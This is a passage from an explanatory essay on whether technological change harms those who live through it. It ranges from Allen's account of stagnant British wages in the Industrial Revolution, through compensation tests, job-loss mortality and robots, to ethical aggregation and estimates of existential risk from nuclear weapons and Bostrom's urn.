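A man who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before the average wage began to rise. Allen attributes the delay to the large amount of capital the new methods needed. Each new job required equipment, as well as a house and a street for the worker, and employers could rarely use more labour instead. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2, which means that when capital becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to labour, employers cut capital per worker by only 2 per cent. Inventions therefore made capital scarce. The profit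 rate rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the mid-nineteenth, and labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half.

Business owners saved roughly a fifth of their profits and landowners a seventh of their rents, while workers saved almost nothing. As income moved to owners, investment rose from about 6 per cent of GDP in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to grow with output. If Allen is right, the decades in which wages lagged behind output made the later gains possible. He also argues that wages could not have kept pace with output, because owners would then have saved too little, but this holds only if nobody else could have done the saving.

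Allen fitted his model to the shares of income in 1770 and 1860, and it correctly reproduced the timing of the changes in between. This is some support for the model, though others might do equally well. Earlier historians blamed the pause on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws (which kept foreign grain out until 1846), all of which made food more expensive. Allen's model produces the pause without them, but this doesn't prove that they had no effect.

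Historians also disagree about the wage figures. Feinstein, whose wage series Allen uses, also allowed for unemployment, family size and the costs of urban life in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), and concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Clark is much more optimistic, and has argued that manual workers' incomes rose faster than output per head. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), he used builders' wages to date the end of technological stagnation to about 1640, long before the factories.

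Much of this dispute is about prices, because a historian who thinks bread was cheap will calculate a higher real wage from the same ten shillings. In *Pessimism Preserved*, Allen built a new price index from what he considered the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's, and it was much closer to Feinstein's. He also found that real wage growth paused even in Clark's own series, though less severely. Clark's estimate of national income has a separate weakness, because he took rents from new leases, which cost more than old ones when prices are rising, as they were around 1800. His method therefore overstates national income in 1801 and understates later growth.

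Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that wages bought little more than before but doubts that capitalists took the difference. If a mill's output per worker doubles while the price of cloth halves, a wage of ten shillings remains the same share of the mill's income, although the owner must sell twice as much cloth to pay it. But the worker spends most of the wage on food and rent, so it buys hardly any more. Crafts finds that labour's share of national income changed little and attributes slow wage growth to slow productivity growth. Allen had anticipated part of this objection by also calculating labour's share in money terms, without adjusting for prices. It still fell, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841.

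The pessimists' figures are more convincing than Clark's, but they still show a small gain. Workers got 12 per cent more while output rose by 46 per cent. That is a poor share of the gains, but workers lost only if something else got worse.

### Smoke, crowding and short lives

Several other things did get worse. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, argue that workers made their modest gains only by working longer hours and living in towns with high death rates. If the working year lengthened by 12 per cent, a 12 per cent rise in yearly earnings would leave hourly earnings unchanged.

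Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, and had recovered only to about 34 in the 1850s. In England as a whole, it rose from about 36 years in 1801 to about 40 in the 1830s, then barely changed until the 1870s. An essay in UnHerd, an online magazine, gives 41.7 years for 1841. The average Briton was therefore not dying younger than in 1800, but a child born in Manchester or Liverpool had a much lower life expectancy than one born in the countryside.

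Most historians who work with army and prison records think men born in the second quarter of the nineteenth century grew up shorter than those born just before them, though they disagree about earlier decades. These records can mislead, because when wages rise, tall and healthy men can find better work than soldiering, so recruits may become shorter even if the population does not. UnHerd also reports that rich boys were over five inches taller than poor ones in 1790. Since few people worked in factories by then, most of that gap must have had older causes.

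Economists have estimated how much of the harm came directly from one industrial pollutant. According to Vickers and Ziebarth, Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon found that coal use explains about a third of the extra mortality in nineteenth-century British towns. The other two-thirds would include the effects of crowding and dirty water, which had made cities deadly since Roman times. Industry was partly responsible for these too, because it drew people into the towns. If life expectancy is 45 in the countryside and 30 in cities, a rise in the urban share of the population from 10 to 30 per cent lowers the average by three years, even though neither place has become less healthy.

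Migrants may have accepted the risk for better pay. Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1981 that workers were not much bothered by the unpleasantness of towns, because employers didn't have to pay much extra to attract them. However, infants faced some of the greatest danger, and they didn't choose to live there.

Population growth is the most important rival explanation for the stagnant wages. When Allen ran his model without it, wages rose almost in step with output. When he instead removed the faster technical progress, inequality didn't rise, but nothing else improved. Population growth can't be the whole explanation, since it continued just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising.

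England's population tripled between 1700 and 1860. In earlier centuries, growth on that scale would have pushed wages down, so industry may have helped workers just by keeping wages flat. Ireland's population also grew quickly, but the country had much less industry to employ people, and about a million died there in the famine of the 1840s. This suggests that many British workers would have been poorer without industry, though the comparison is imperfect because Ireland also had a different system of landholding and depended heavily on a single crop. If industry itself caused some of the population growth, perhaps by letting couples marry younger, its net benefit to workers was smaller.

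So the claim of a century of harm is too strong for Britain as a whole. Children in the large cities were worse off for several decades, and so were the handloom weavers who lost their trade and found no work as good. The evidence suggests that most other workers gained very little for about two generations.

### Transitions that helped at once

Vaccination brought benefits without a long harmful phase first. Edward Jenner introduced the smallpox vaccine in 1796, so the generation whose wages stood still gained protection from one of its worst diseases. Later childhood vaccines, which prevented about 3 million deaths a year, also protected the first children who got them.

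Sanitation also worked quickly, although historians disagree about how many deaths it prevented. In a poor country where most people live off the land, it can lower wages if deaths fall before farms become more productive, because the same food has to feed more people. But it is strange to call this a harm from sanitation, as sceptics do, since the extra people are the ones it kept alive, and few of them would have chosen to die instead.

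Electricity is a mixed case. Vickers and Ziebarth explain that factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with electric motors, and had to reorganise the whole shop floor to get the full benefit. This delayed the gains but left nobody worse off. At home, electric light was immediately cleaner and safer than gas or paraffin. Families without a connection mostly lived as before, though some breathed smoke from the power stations.

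Pessimists explain these exceptions by arguing that a technology which directly meets a need does good from the start, while one that changes how people produce things, or gives some groups more power, benefits the powerful first and hurts others. This is plausible, because no landlord or employer can take away a vaccinated child's immunity, but a steam engine's output belongs to its owner. Workers gain from the engine only if goods become cheaper or employers have to compete for labour, and Allen's model shows how this can take decades.

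But the rule fits the cases badly. Farming meets the most basic need, yet it is the pessimists' main example of harm. Electricity transformed production without a comparable period of misery. Vickers and Ziebarth also think that many who had to leave farming during the second wave of industrialisation, from about 1860 to 1930, suffered only temporarily. Cigarettes gave smokers what they wanted and hardly changed who held power, yet they have killed more people than most machines. Saying that farming was "really" about power and that nobody "really" needed cigarettes would save the rule, but it would then only describe outcomes we already know.

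The two main cases also seem to have had different causes. Farmers' health suffered because of poorer diets, infection and more closely spaced births, while British wages stagnated because capital was scarce and the population was growing. Someone predicting the effects of a new technology would do better to look for conditions like these than to ask whether the technology meets needs directly.

Two harmful transitions can show that a transition may harm the people who live through it, but not how often this happens, especially when the people who proposed the rule already knew how both had turned out. Two cases are also too few to establish a trend, such as the suggestion by some pessimists that the harmful phase is getting shorter, from ten thousand years to one hundred. Dozens of countries have industrialised since Britain, and they provide more evidence. South Korea industrialised from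 the 1960s, and within a generation its real wages rose severalfold and life expectancy went from the mid-fifties to over 70, though Koreans also worked very long hours in dangerous factories. South Korea could adopt within a few decades what Britain had taken more than a century to develop, because vaccines, sewers and modern machinery already existed.

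## What changes when many gain a little and a few lose a lot?

Machine-made cloth saved millions of shoppers a little money each but destroyed the handloom weavers' trade. Economists usually judge such a change by the compensation test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in the late 1930s. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

Suppose an innovation makes a product cheaper, so that 10 million people gain $16 each in a year, while 10,000 people who made the old product lose $15,000 each. In total, the winners gain $160 million and the losers lose $150 million. If each winner gave $15 to the losers, that would cover all the losses and leave each winner $1 better off, so the innovation passes the compensation test.

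### Compensation that nobody pays

The test doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers. Hicks called a change that passes it "an unequivocal improvement", and Kaldor thought that whether to pay the losers was a political question on which economists had no special authority. According to the reference entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Hicks did want reformers to spell out what compensation would be appropriate, though he did not recommend always paying it.

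DeMartino's *Harming Irreparably*, a critique of the test, repeats an objection from the economist Amartya Sen. If the winners compensate the losers, the test is unnecessary, because some people have gained and nobody has lost. If the winners could pay but don't, it is unclear why the change is an improvement.

Losers are rarely compensated in full, partly because doing so is expensive. Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, argue that finding the losers, measuring their losses and paying them usually costs more than the net gain. In the example above, these costs would wipe out the $10 million net gain if they exceeded $1,000 per loser. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, adds that people who expect compensation have less reason to limit their losses, and that the winners are hard to organise.

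Governments compensate some losers. Kaplow, a legal scholar, notes that they pay in full when they take land or buildings, give partial relief for some tax reforms and deregulation, and offer nothing for most changes in spending. People whose trade disappears usually get nothing designed for that loss, though programs created for other purposes may help them. Vickers and Ziebarth point out that England's old Poor Law, meant for people hit by bad harvests, ended up supporting workers whom machines had replaced. American disability insurance did something similar as factory jobs disappeared.

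Money also can't make up for every loss. DeMartino's examples include shame, the break-up of a community and the death of a child. He cites research in which offering a community money sometimes reduced its support for a harmful public project, perhaps because people saw the money as a bribe.

### Does everyone win in the end?

Defenders of the test reply that we should judge it over many changes instead of one. The blacksmith who lost his trade to the car could still buy cloth, steel and medicine made cheaper by inventions that had displaced other workers. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, whom DeMartino quotes, asks whether you would rather be born into a society that forbids every innovation that harms anyone and stays at $3 a day, or one that allows such innovations and reaches $137.

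Zerbe and Scott tested the idea by simulating public projects that each had benefits greater than their costs. Taxpayers shared the costs roughly as Americans share income tax, and a random group of people shared the benefits. After about 20 projects, about 90 per cent of people had gained overall. That share then stopped rising, because the top tenth of earners were paying about 70 per cent of the costs. When everyone paid the same, most runs ended with no losers. Even when 40 per cent of the chosen projects cost more than they were worth, an average of 78 per cent of people still gained.

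The result depends on wins being spread across the population. Zerbe and Scott also let each win raise a person's chance of winning again. At least nine-tenths of the population gained in 91 per cent of runs when the boost was under 10 per cent, but in only 60 per cent of runs when they included boosts of up to 30 per cent. In real economies the same people often lose repeatedly. A machinist in a declining town may lose his job, then see his house lose value and the local hospital close.

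The reply also holds only if each loss is small, and the simulation is too optimistic here because the largest loss anyone can suffer in it is a tax bill. If 100 innovations like the one in the opening example arrived in turn, and the losers were chosen at random each time, about 90 per cent of people would never lose and would end up $1,600 better off. The others would be at least $13,000 worse off. After 1,000 such innovations, about a quarter of people would still be worse off overall. Large losses that hit few people take a very long time to average out, perhaps longer than a working life.

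McCloskey's question is a good argument against banning every harmful innovation, but it leaves out the option of allowing innovation and helping the people it harms. She mentions this option herself when she refers to a safety net like Norway's.

### When a lost dollar counts for more

The compensation test treats a dollar as equally valuable whoever has it. An essay at Econlib objects that we can't assume $100 lost by one person exactly offsets $100 gained by another. Losing rent money would hurt most people more than gaining the same sum on top of a comfortable income would please them.

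Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount of wellbeing, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 adds as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. Suppose everyone in the opening example starts on $50,000 a year. Each winner gains ln(50,016/50,000), or 0.00032 units of wellbeing, and the 10 million winners together gain about 3,200. Each loser's wellbeing falls by ln(50,000/35,000), or 0.357 units, and the 10,000 losers together lose about 3,570. The innovation therefore lowers total wellbeing even though it adds $10 million to total income.

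Distributional weights build this idea into a cost-benefit analysis. The analyst multiplies each person's gain or loss by

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^*η*,

where *η* (eta) sets how quickly a dollar loses value as people get richer. An *η* of 0 gives the ordinary compensation test, and an *η* of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility, so that a dollar counts double for someone on half the reference income. The British Treasury's guidance uses 1.3, which makes that dollar count about 2.5 times. American federal guidance allowed similar weights from 2023, but the government withdrew it in 2025.

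A large loss needs an average weight, because each dollar lost makes the loser poorer and so raises the weight of the next. If *η* is 1 and a person's income falls from $50,000 to $35,000, the first dollar lost has a weight of 1, the last has a weight of 1.43, and the average is 1.19. The table applies different weights to the same innovation, with $50,000 as the reference income.

| Assumption | Total gain | Total loss |
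|---|---|---|
| No weights | $160 million | $150 million |
| *η* = 1, losers start on $50,000 | $160 million | $178 million |
| *η* = 2, losers start on $50,000 | $160 million | $214 million |
| *η* = 1, losers start on $30,000 | $160 million | $347 million |

When winners and losers start with the same income, logarithmic weights change only close decisions. If the winners gained $18 each instead of $16, the innovation would pass even with the weights. The weights matter much more when the losers were poor to begin with.

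Critics of distributional weights say that a government should choose whatever produces the most total income and then help the poor through taxes and benefits, because this wastes less than choosing projects that produce less income. That is sensible where such taxes and benefits exist, but without them the people who lose out still go uncompensated.

### What happens to people who lose their jobs

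Weights capture only the fall in income, but losing a job can do much more harm than that. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, followed men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left the firm between 1980 and 1986 and its workforce in the following year was at least 30 per cent below its earlier peak. They matched the men's earnings records to death records up to 2006 and compared the displaced men with similar men who were not displaced.

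In the year after displacement, the men's death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. Among men with a yearly risk of death of 0.4 per cent, that means two to four extra deaths per 1,000. The increase shrank quickly but was still 10 to 15 per cent after twenty years. If it lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Men close to retirement were little affected.

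Firms might lay off their sickest workers first, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, counting both the men who stayed and those who left. The results were consistent with their main finding. Displaced men's long-run earnings were 15 to 20 per cent lower. If the usual link between earnings and death rates holds, this loss could explain half to three-quarters of the long-run rise in mortality, and less stable earnings could explain about another fifth.

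The size of the effect probably depends on the place and time. Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s, and these men had lost unusually secure jobs. In Sweden, men who lost their jobs when workplaces closed had higher death rates for up to four years, but a Finnish study found no such effect. Europeans often have health insurance that doesn't depend on their job, and many lose less income when they lose a job. The Pennsylvania study also measures the harm of losing a good job for any reason, including recession and foreign competition, not just new machines.

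Even a smaller effect would matter a lot in a cost-benefit analysis. If 10,000 displaced workers each lose one year of life, worth $250,000 on the usual value of a statistical life, together they lose $2.5 billion. The 10 million winners in the opening example, gaining $16 a year each, would take almost 16 years to gain that much. Because the deaths come late, discounting at 3 per cent over 30 years reduces the loss to about $1 billion, or just over six years of gains. Displacement also affects workers' families. Stevens, an economist at the University of California, Davis, lists a higher risk of divorce, and worse health, schooling and job prospects for the children.

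Studies of industrial robots come closer to isolating the effect of technology. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, comparing places that had many jobs in industries adopting robots, such as car making, with places that had few. To separate the effect of robots from local troubles, they based their estimates on how robots spread through the same industries in Europe. After allowing for the cheaper goods that robots bring to other areas, they estimated in 2020 that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The United States added about one robot per 1,000 workers over those years.

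*Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) found that automation between 1993 and 2007 also raised death rates among men and women aged 45 to 54, with more deaths from drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease, though the pattern varied by age and sex. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the effect of each extra robot per 1,000 workers at eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men in that age group, and four per 100,000 women. Roughly 550 per 100,000 American men of that age died each year, so eight more is a rise of about 1.5 per cent. The effect on middle-aged men was weaker in states with more generous Medicaid (public health insurance for the poor) and unemployment insurance, mainly because fewer of them died by suicide or overdose.

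Similarly, *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) found that overdose deaths rose in counties that lost a car assembly plant, compared with manufacturing counties whose plants stayed open. But job losses are not the only cause of these deaths. *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries* also cites careless opioid prescribing from the late 1990s, the spread of fentanyl since 2013, and obesity. Areas that were losing jobs may have been hit harder partly because opioids were so easy to get.

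Robots also make some workers safer. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* compared areas of the United States and found about 1.2 fewer workplace injuries a year per 100 workers for each standard deviation of extra exposure to robots. It also found more drug- and alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems in the exposed areas. In Germany, it found that more robots meant less physically demanding work and 5 per cent less disability. Robots can therefore benefit people who keep their jobs while causing deaths among others in the same town. Comparisons between areas also miss any benefit that reaches the whole country equally, such as cheaper cars, so none of these death rates gives the net effect of robots on health.

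### Who fights and who stays at home

A worker who stands to lose $15,000 has a strong reason to join a union, write to a politician or break a machine, but a shopper who stands to gain $16 has no reason to do so, because even writing a letter might take more time than $16 is worth. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little, even when the large group has more to gain in total.

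Mokyr applies this logic to new technology. People can support a product by buying it, but refusing to buy it has no effect on what others do. People who stand to lose from a technology therefore try to move the decision from the market to parliaments, courts and licensing agencies, where they have a better chance of stopping it. Mokyr thinks such resistance is usually rational and has helped to make rapid technological progress rare in history. Voters may also ask for more caution than the risks justify, because a failed drug is easier to see than the patients whom a delayed one would have saved.

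Not all resistance is a mistake, however. Mokyr notes that opponents sometimes want a different new technology from the one the market would choose. Workers who can't get compensation by asking may get it by threatening to obstruct the new technology. He sees modern welfare and farm support partly as payments to groups that lost from industrial change.

Harmful technologies can survive for the same reason that useful ones get blocked. Suppose a factory earns its owners an extra $100 million a year by releasing smoke over 10 million people, and the smoke raises each person's yearly risk of death by 1.5 in a million. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, each person loses only $15 a year, too little to justify suing. The total loss is $150 million a year, and the smoke kills about 15 people annually, but nobody knows which deaths it caused. The owners, however, know exactly what they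 would lose if the government made them clean up.

Nineteenth-century coal smoke fits this pattern well. Research cited by Vickers and Ziebarth found that infant mortality in British towns was about 7 per cent higher for each standard deviation of extra coal use. If 150 of every 1,000 babies were already dying, that would mean about ten more deaths per 1,000, and no parent could have known that smoke had killed their child. Leaded petrol was similar, in that a few firms made the profits while millions of children each lost a few IQ points.

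The amount of protest is a poor guide to the amount of harm. Weavers protested more than the parents of babies who died from coal smoke because the weavers knew what had hurt them. Regulators can partly correct for this by measuring harms that nobody complains about, but they also have to get a policy adopted. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, studied ten pieces of American environmental legislation and described ways to spread a policy's costs and benefits to give it a better chance of adoption, such as phasing it in or attaching it to another law.

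### Can small gains add up to more than a death?

At a value of $10 million per statistical life, a gain of just over $1 each for 10 million people outweighs one expected death. Many philosophers find this conclusion unacceptable, no matter how many people gain.

The best-known example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A worker named Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. His hand is crushed, and he is getting painful electric shocks. His colleagues can either interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes to free him or leave him there for an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they must free him immediately, however many people are watching.

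Scanlon explains this verdict by comparing people's objections one at a time. Jones can object to another hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football. His objection is stronger than any viewer's, and the objections of a billion viewers don't add up to a stronger one. By the same reasoning, a weaver's ruin can outweigh cheaper shirts no matter how many people buy them.

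People who think small gains do add up reply that we all accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. The philosopher Alastair Norcross used the example of speed limits. A much lower limit would save lives, and its main drawback would be longer journeys, yet few people think we are obliged to introduce it. Norcross also argued that it seems better for one person to die than for many people each to suffer something slightly less bad than death, and better for those people to suffer that than for many more to suffer something slightly milder. Enough of these steps lead to the conclusion that one death is better than a vast number of headaches. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step fails, or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next.

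Scanlon's defenders can answer the speed-limit example by pointing to risk. Each driver saves time every day and may reasonably think this worth a tiny chance of dying, so the limit can be justified without adding up gains across different people. Jones, however, is already being harmed, and he gets nothing from the broadcast that could make up for his pain.

This answer has a weakness. In a large country, we know that some drivers will die under the higher limit, even though we don't know which ones. If we knew who would die next year, many of us would feel obliged to slow traffic down for them. It is hard to see why knowing their names should matter so much when the number of deaths would be the same either way.

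Some philosophers, including Alex Voorhoeve, defend a middle position: smaller claims can add up to outweigh a larger one, but only if they are serious enough compared with it. A thousand lost legs might outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could. This fits most people's judgement about Jones, but it needs a dividing line, and everyday gains don't all fall on one side of it, since $16 would buy lunch for most shoppers but medicine for a few.

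The defence from risk works best when the people in danger share the benefits and don't know in advance that they will lose. Drivers mostly meet both conditions. A child who lives beside a main road, in a family without a car, breathes the exhaust but benefits much less than drivers do. Once power looms were spreading, handloom weavers knew that their trade was going to disappear.

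## Does a good record so far tell us about technologies to come?

Critics have warned about many inventions that went on to do far more good than harm, and no invention has yet destroyed civilisation. Even people who worry about future inventions accept this. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the effect of human creativity so far overwhelmingly positive.

Most major inventions since 1800 have turned out well, and the argument from this record is strongest when it also explains why. Mokyr argues that people notice damage and repair it. Richer societies also spend a larger share of their money on safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points out that rich countries have given health a growing share of their research spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply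 since 1970. If this continues, society will be better prepared for each new technology than it was for the one before.

This is good evidence that a typical new technology will do more good than harm. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters.

### What a hundred successes can rule out

Suppose each major technology has the same chance *p* of causing an existential catastrophe. The chance that *n* technologies in a row avoid one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives this chance for 100 technologies.

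| Risk per technology | Chance that 100 in a row cause no catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 3 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% |

We should therefore expect a clean record even if every technology had carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing everyone. That risk is large, because with 8.2 billion people alive it amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths for each technology, not counting people not yet born.

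Statisticians often treat a hypothesis as ruled out if it gave the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance. By that standard, 100 successes rule out risks above about 3 per cent. The true risk may be far lower, but we can't tell that from the record alone.

Most inventions could never have ended civilisation, so their safety is not evidence about the few that could. The safety of sewing machines, for example, doesn't help us estimate the danger of engineered viruses. Counting 10,000 inventions with no catastrophe lowers the limit to 0.03 per cent, but if only five of them could have ended civilisation, the same calculation for those five rules out only risks above 45 per cent.

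### Would anyone be left to record a failure?

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone when they estimate it from past frequencies, because nobody would be alive to look back on one. The paper is about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but the same reasoning applies to inventions. However dangerous inventions have been, anyone alive to check will find that none has killed everyone.

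Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, even if we could not have had any other. He compares two studies of diet. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is no evidence about the diet's effects. If the researcher instead picks ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them live to 100, that is good evidence for the diet. Everyone is alive at the end of both studies, but the researcher chose the people in the first study because they had survived.

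Thomas thinks our position is closer to the second study. Suppose 1,000 civilisations have technologies that carry no risk and another 1,000 have technologies that each carry a 5 per cent risk. After 100 technologies, all the safe civilisations remain, but only about six of the others do. Every survivor has a clean record, but more than 99 per cent of them are safe, so survival is evidence of low risk. Thomas accepts that past frequencies tend to understate the danger among worlds that have survived, but he calculates that the two effects cancel out.

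His reply is convincing, but it only shows that the evidence is as strong as it was before the objection. If the dangerous civilisations had faced a risk of 1 in 1,000 per technology, about 905 of them would have survived, and people in those civilisations could hardly tell whether theirs was a dangerous one.

### Nuclear weapons and the deaths that have not happened

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed perhaps 200,000 people, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. That averages about 2,500 deaths a year over the 81 years since 1945, compared with 1.2 million a year from road crashes. By this measure, nuclear weapons are among the less harmful technologies of the twentieth century.

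Forecasts give a very different picture. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events, about threats to humanity. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median specialist gave an 8 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster a 4 per cent chance, that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100. A tenth of the population is 820 million people, so these forecasts imply at least 33 to 66 million expected deaths, or roughly 420,000 to 840,000 a year.

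Williams and colleagues also ran their own survey about a smaller catastrophe, in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate of its probability was 5 per cent among 110 experts and 1 per cent among 41 superforecasters. These figures aren't enough to calculate expected deaths, because a nuclear war could kill far more than 10 million people. For example, the 5 per cent might consist of a 4 per cent chance of a war that kills 20 million people and a 1 per cent chance of one that kills 2 billion. The larger war, though less likely, would then contribute 20 million expected deaths, compared with 0.8 million from the smaller one.

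Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks near misses could tell us more than a clean record does, and gives the Concorde airliner as an example. Before July 2000 no passenger had died in a Concorde crash, so the plane looked like the safest aircraft in the world. But its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the July 2000 crash, a tyre burst, the tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the plane came down. Engineers had already seen the first two steps happen repeatedly, and could have estimated how likely the other two were from fires on other aircraft.

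Hellman applies the same method to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American destroyers attacked Soviet submarines without knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. One captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm one, but another officer talked him out of it. Hellman considers 25 per cent a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have used it. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If Kennedy was right, that crisis alone adds 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points to the average yearly risk since 1955, the year Hellman uses as the start of nuclear deterrence.

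Hellman roughly estimates the total risk of nuclear war at 1 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1955 to 2026 without a nuclear war was about 49 per cent, so the lack of one so far is very weak evidence against his figure. A child born today would have a 57 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war within 85 years.

However, every near miss is also a case in which something stopped the escalation. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, none of which did. It does not give a probability of war. If there were 60 such incidents in about 70 years and each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in war, the risk was a little under 1 per cent a year. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance, the risk was ten times lower. Sixty incidents without a war would be likely in either case, so we can't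 tell from the list which figure is closer to the truth.

CRASSH's *Less Hollywood More Car Crash* notes that calm judgment has tended to prevail in both false alarms and deliberate provocations. It also reports that in 2008 Hellman put the yearly chance of nuclear war from a crisis like Cuba at between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, even though it covers only one type of crisis. Near misses are good evidence that the risk was not negligible, but they don't give a reliable estimate of expected deaths.

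A fair assessment of nuclear weapons should also include their possible benefits. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* suggests that they may have prevented large conventional wars between the major powers. The Second World War killed about 80 million people. If nuclear weapons prevent one war of that size per century, they save an average of 800,000 lives a year, close to the upper figure for expected deaths above. But if the yearly risk of nuclear war never falls, the chance that one happens grows over time. At 0.5 per cent a year, it reaches 39 per cent over one century and 92 per cent over five.

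### Drawing from the urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. They can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

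His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. Governments could not keep the method secret for long, and they could not confiscate all the world's glass. Nobody knew before the 1930s that nuclear bombs would be hard to make.

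A technology could also be a black ball without being available to everyone. It might give an advantage to whichever state attacks first, or give millions of people a reason to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster. Or scientists might misjudge how dangerous it is. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

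Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

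One objection is that the balls' colours aren't fixed, because how dangerous a technology is depends on what defences people have when it arrives. A new virus threatens a world without vaccines far more than one that can produce them in months, so earlier inventions can make later ones safer. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability can end once people can afford a defence.

Clancy gives evidence that scientists respond to threats. In 2008, American government spending on research into each disease roughly corresponded to the number of deaths it caused. The institute responsible for infectious diseases received large budget increases in response to AIDS, and again in the 2000s in anticipation of bioterrorism. Within months of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, about 5 per cent of new scientific papers were about it.

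Adaptation works best when the early harm is survivable and a defence is possible. AIDS killed tens of millions of people despite the research. Eighty years after the first nuclear weapons, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack. Political defences can also be hard to adopt. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of nuclear states would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter. The median expert also gave only a 15 per cent chance that the states would set one up.

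Bostrom argues that protection against every kind of black ball would require worldwide surveillance in real time. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls but disputes this remedy. It argues that a state able to watch everyone could become a permanent tyranny, which might be as bad as some of the disasters the surveillance was meant to prevent.

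### Is faster science still worth it?

The urn illustrates a possible danger but doesn't measure it. Clancy, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to measure one version. He expects that advances in biology will soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses, starting what he calls a "time of perils". Faster science brings both its benefits and this period sooner. To weigh the two, he compares a world in which science continues as usual with one in which it pauses for a year.

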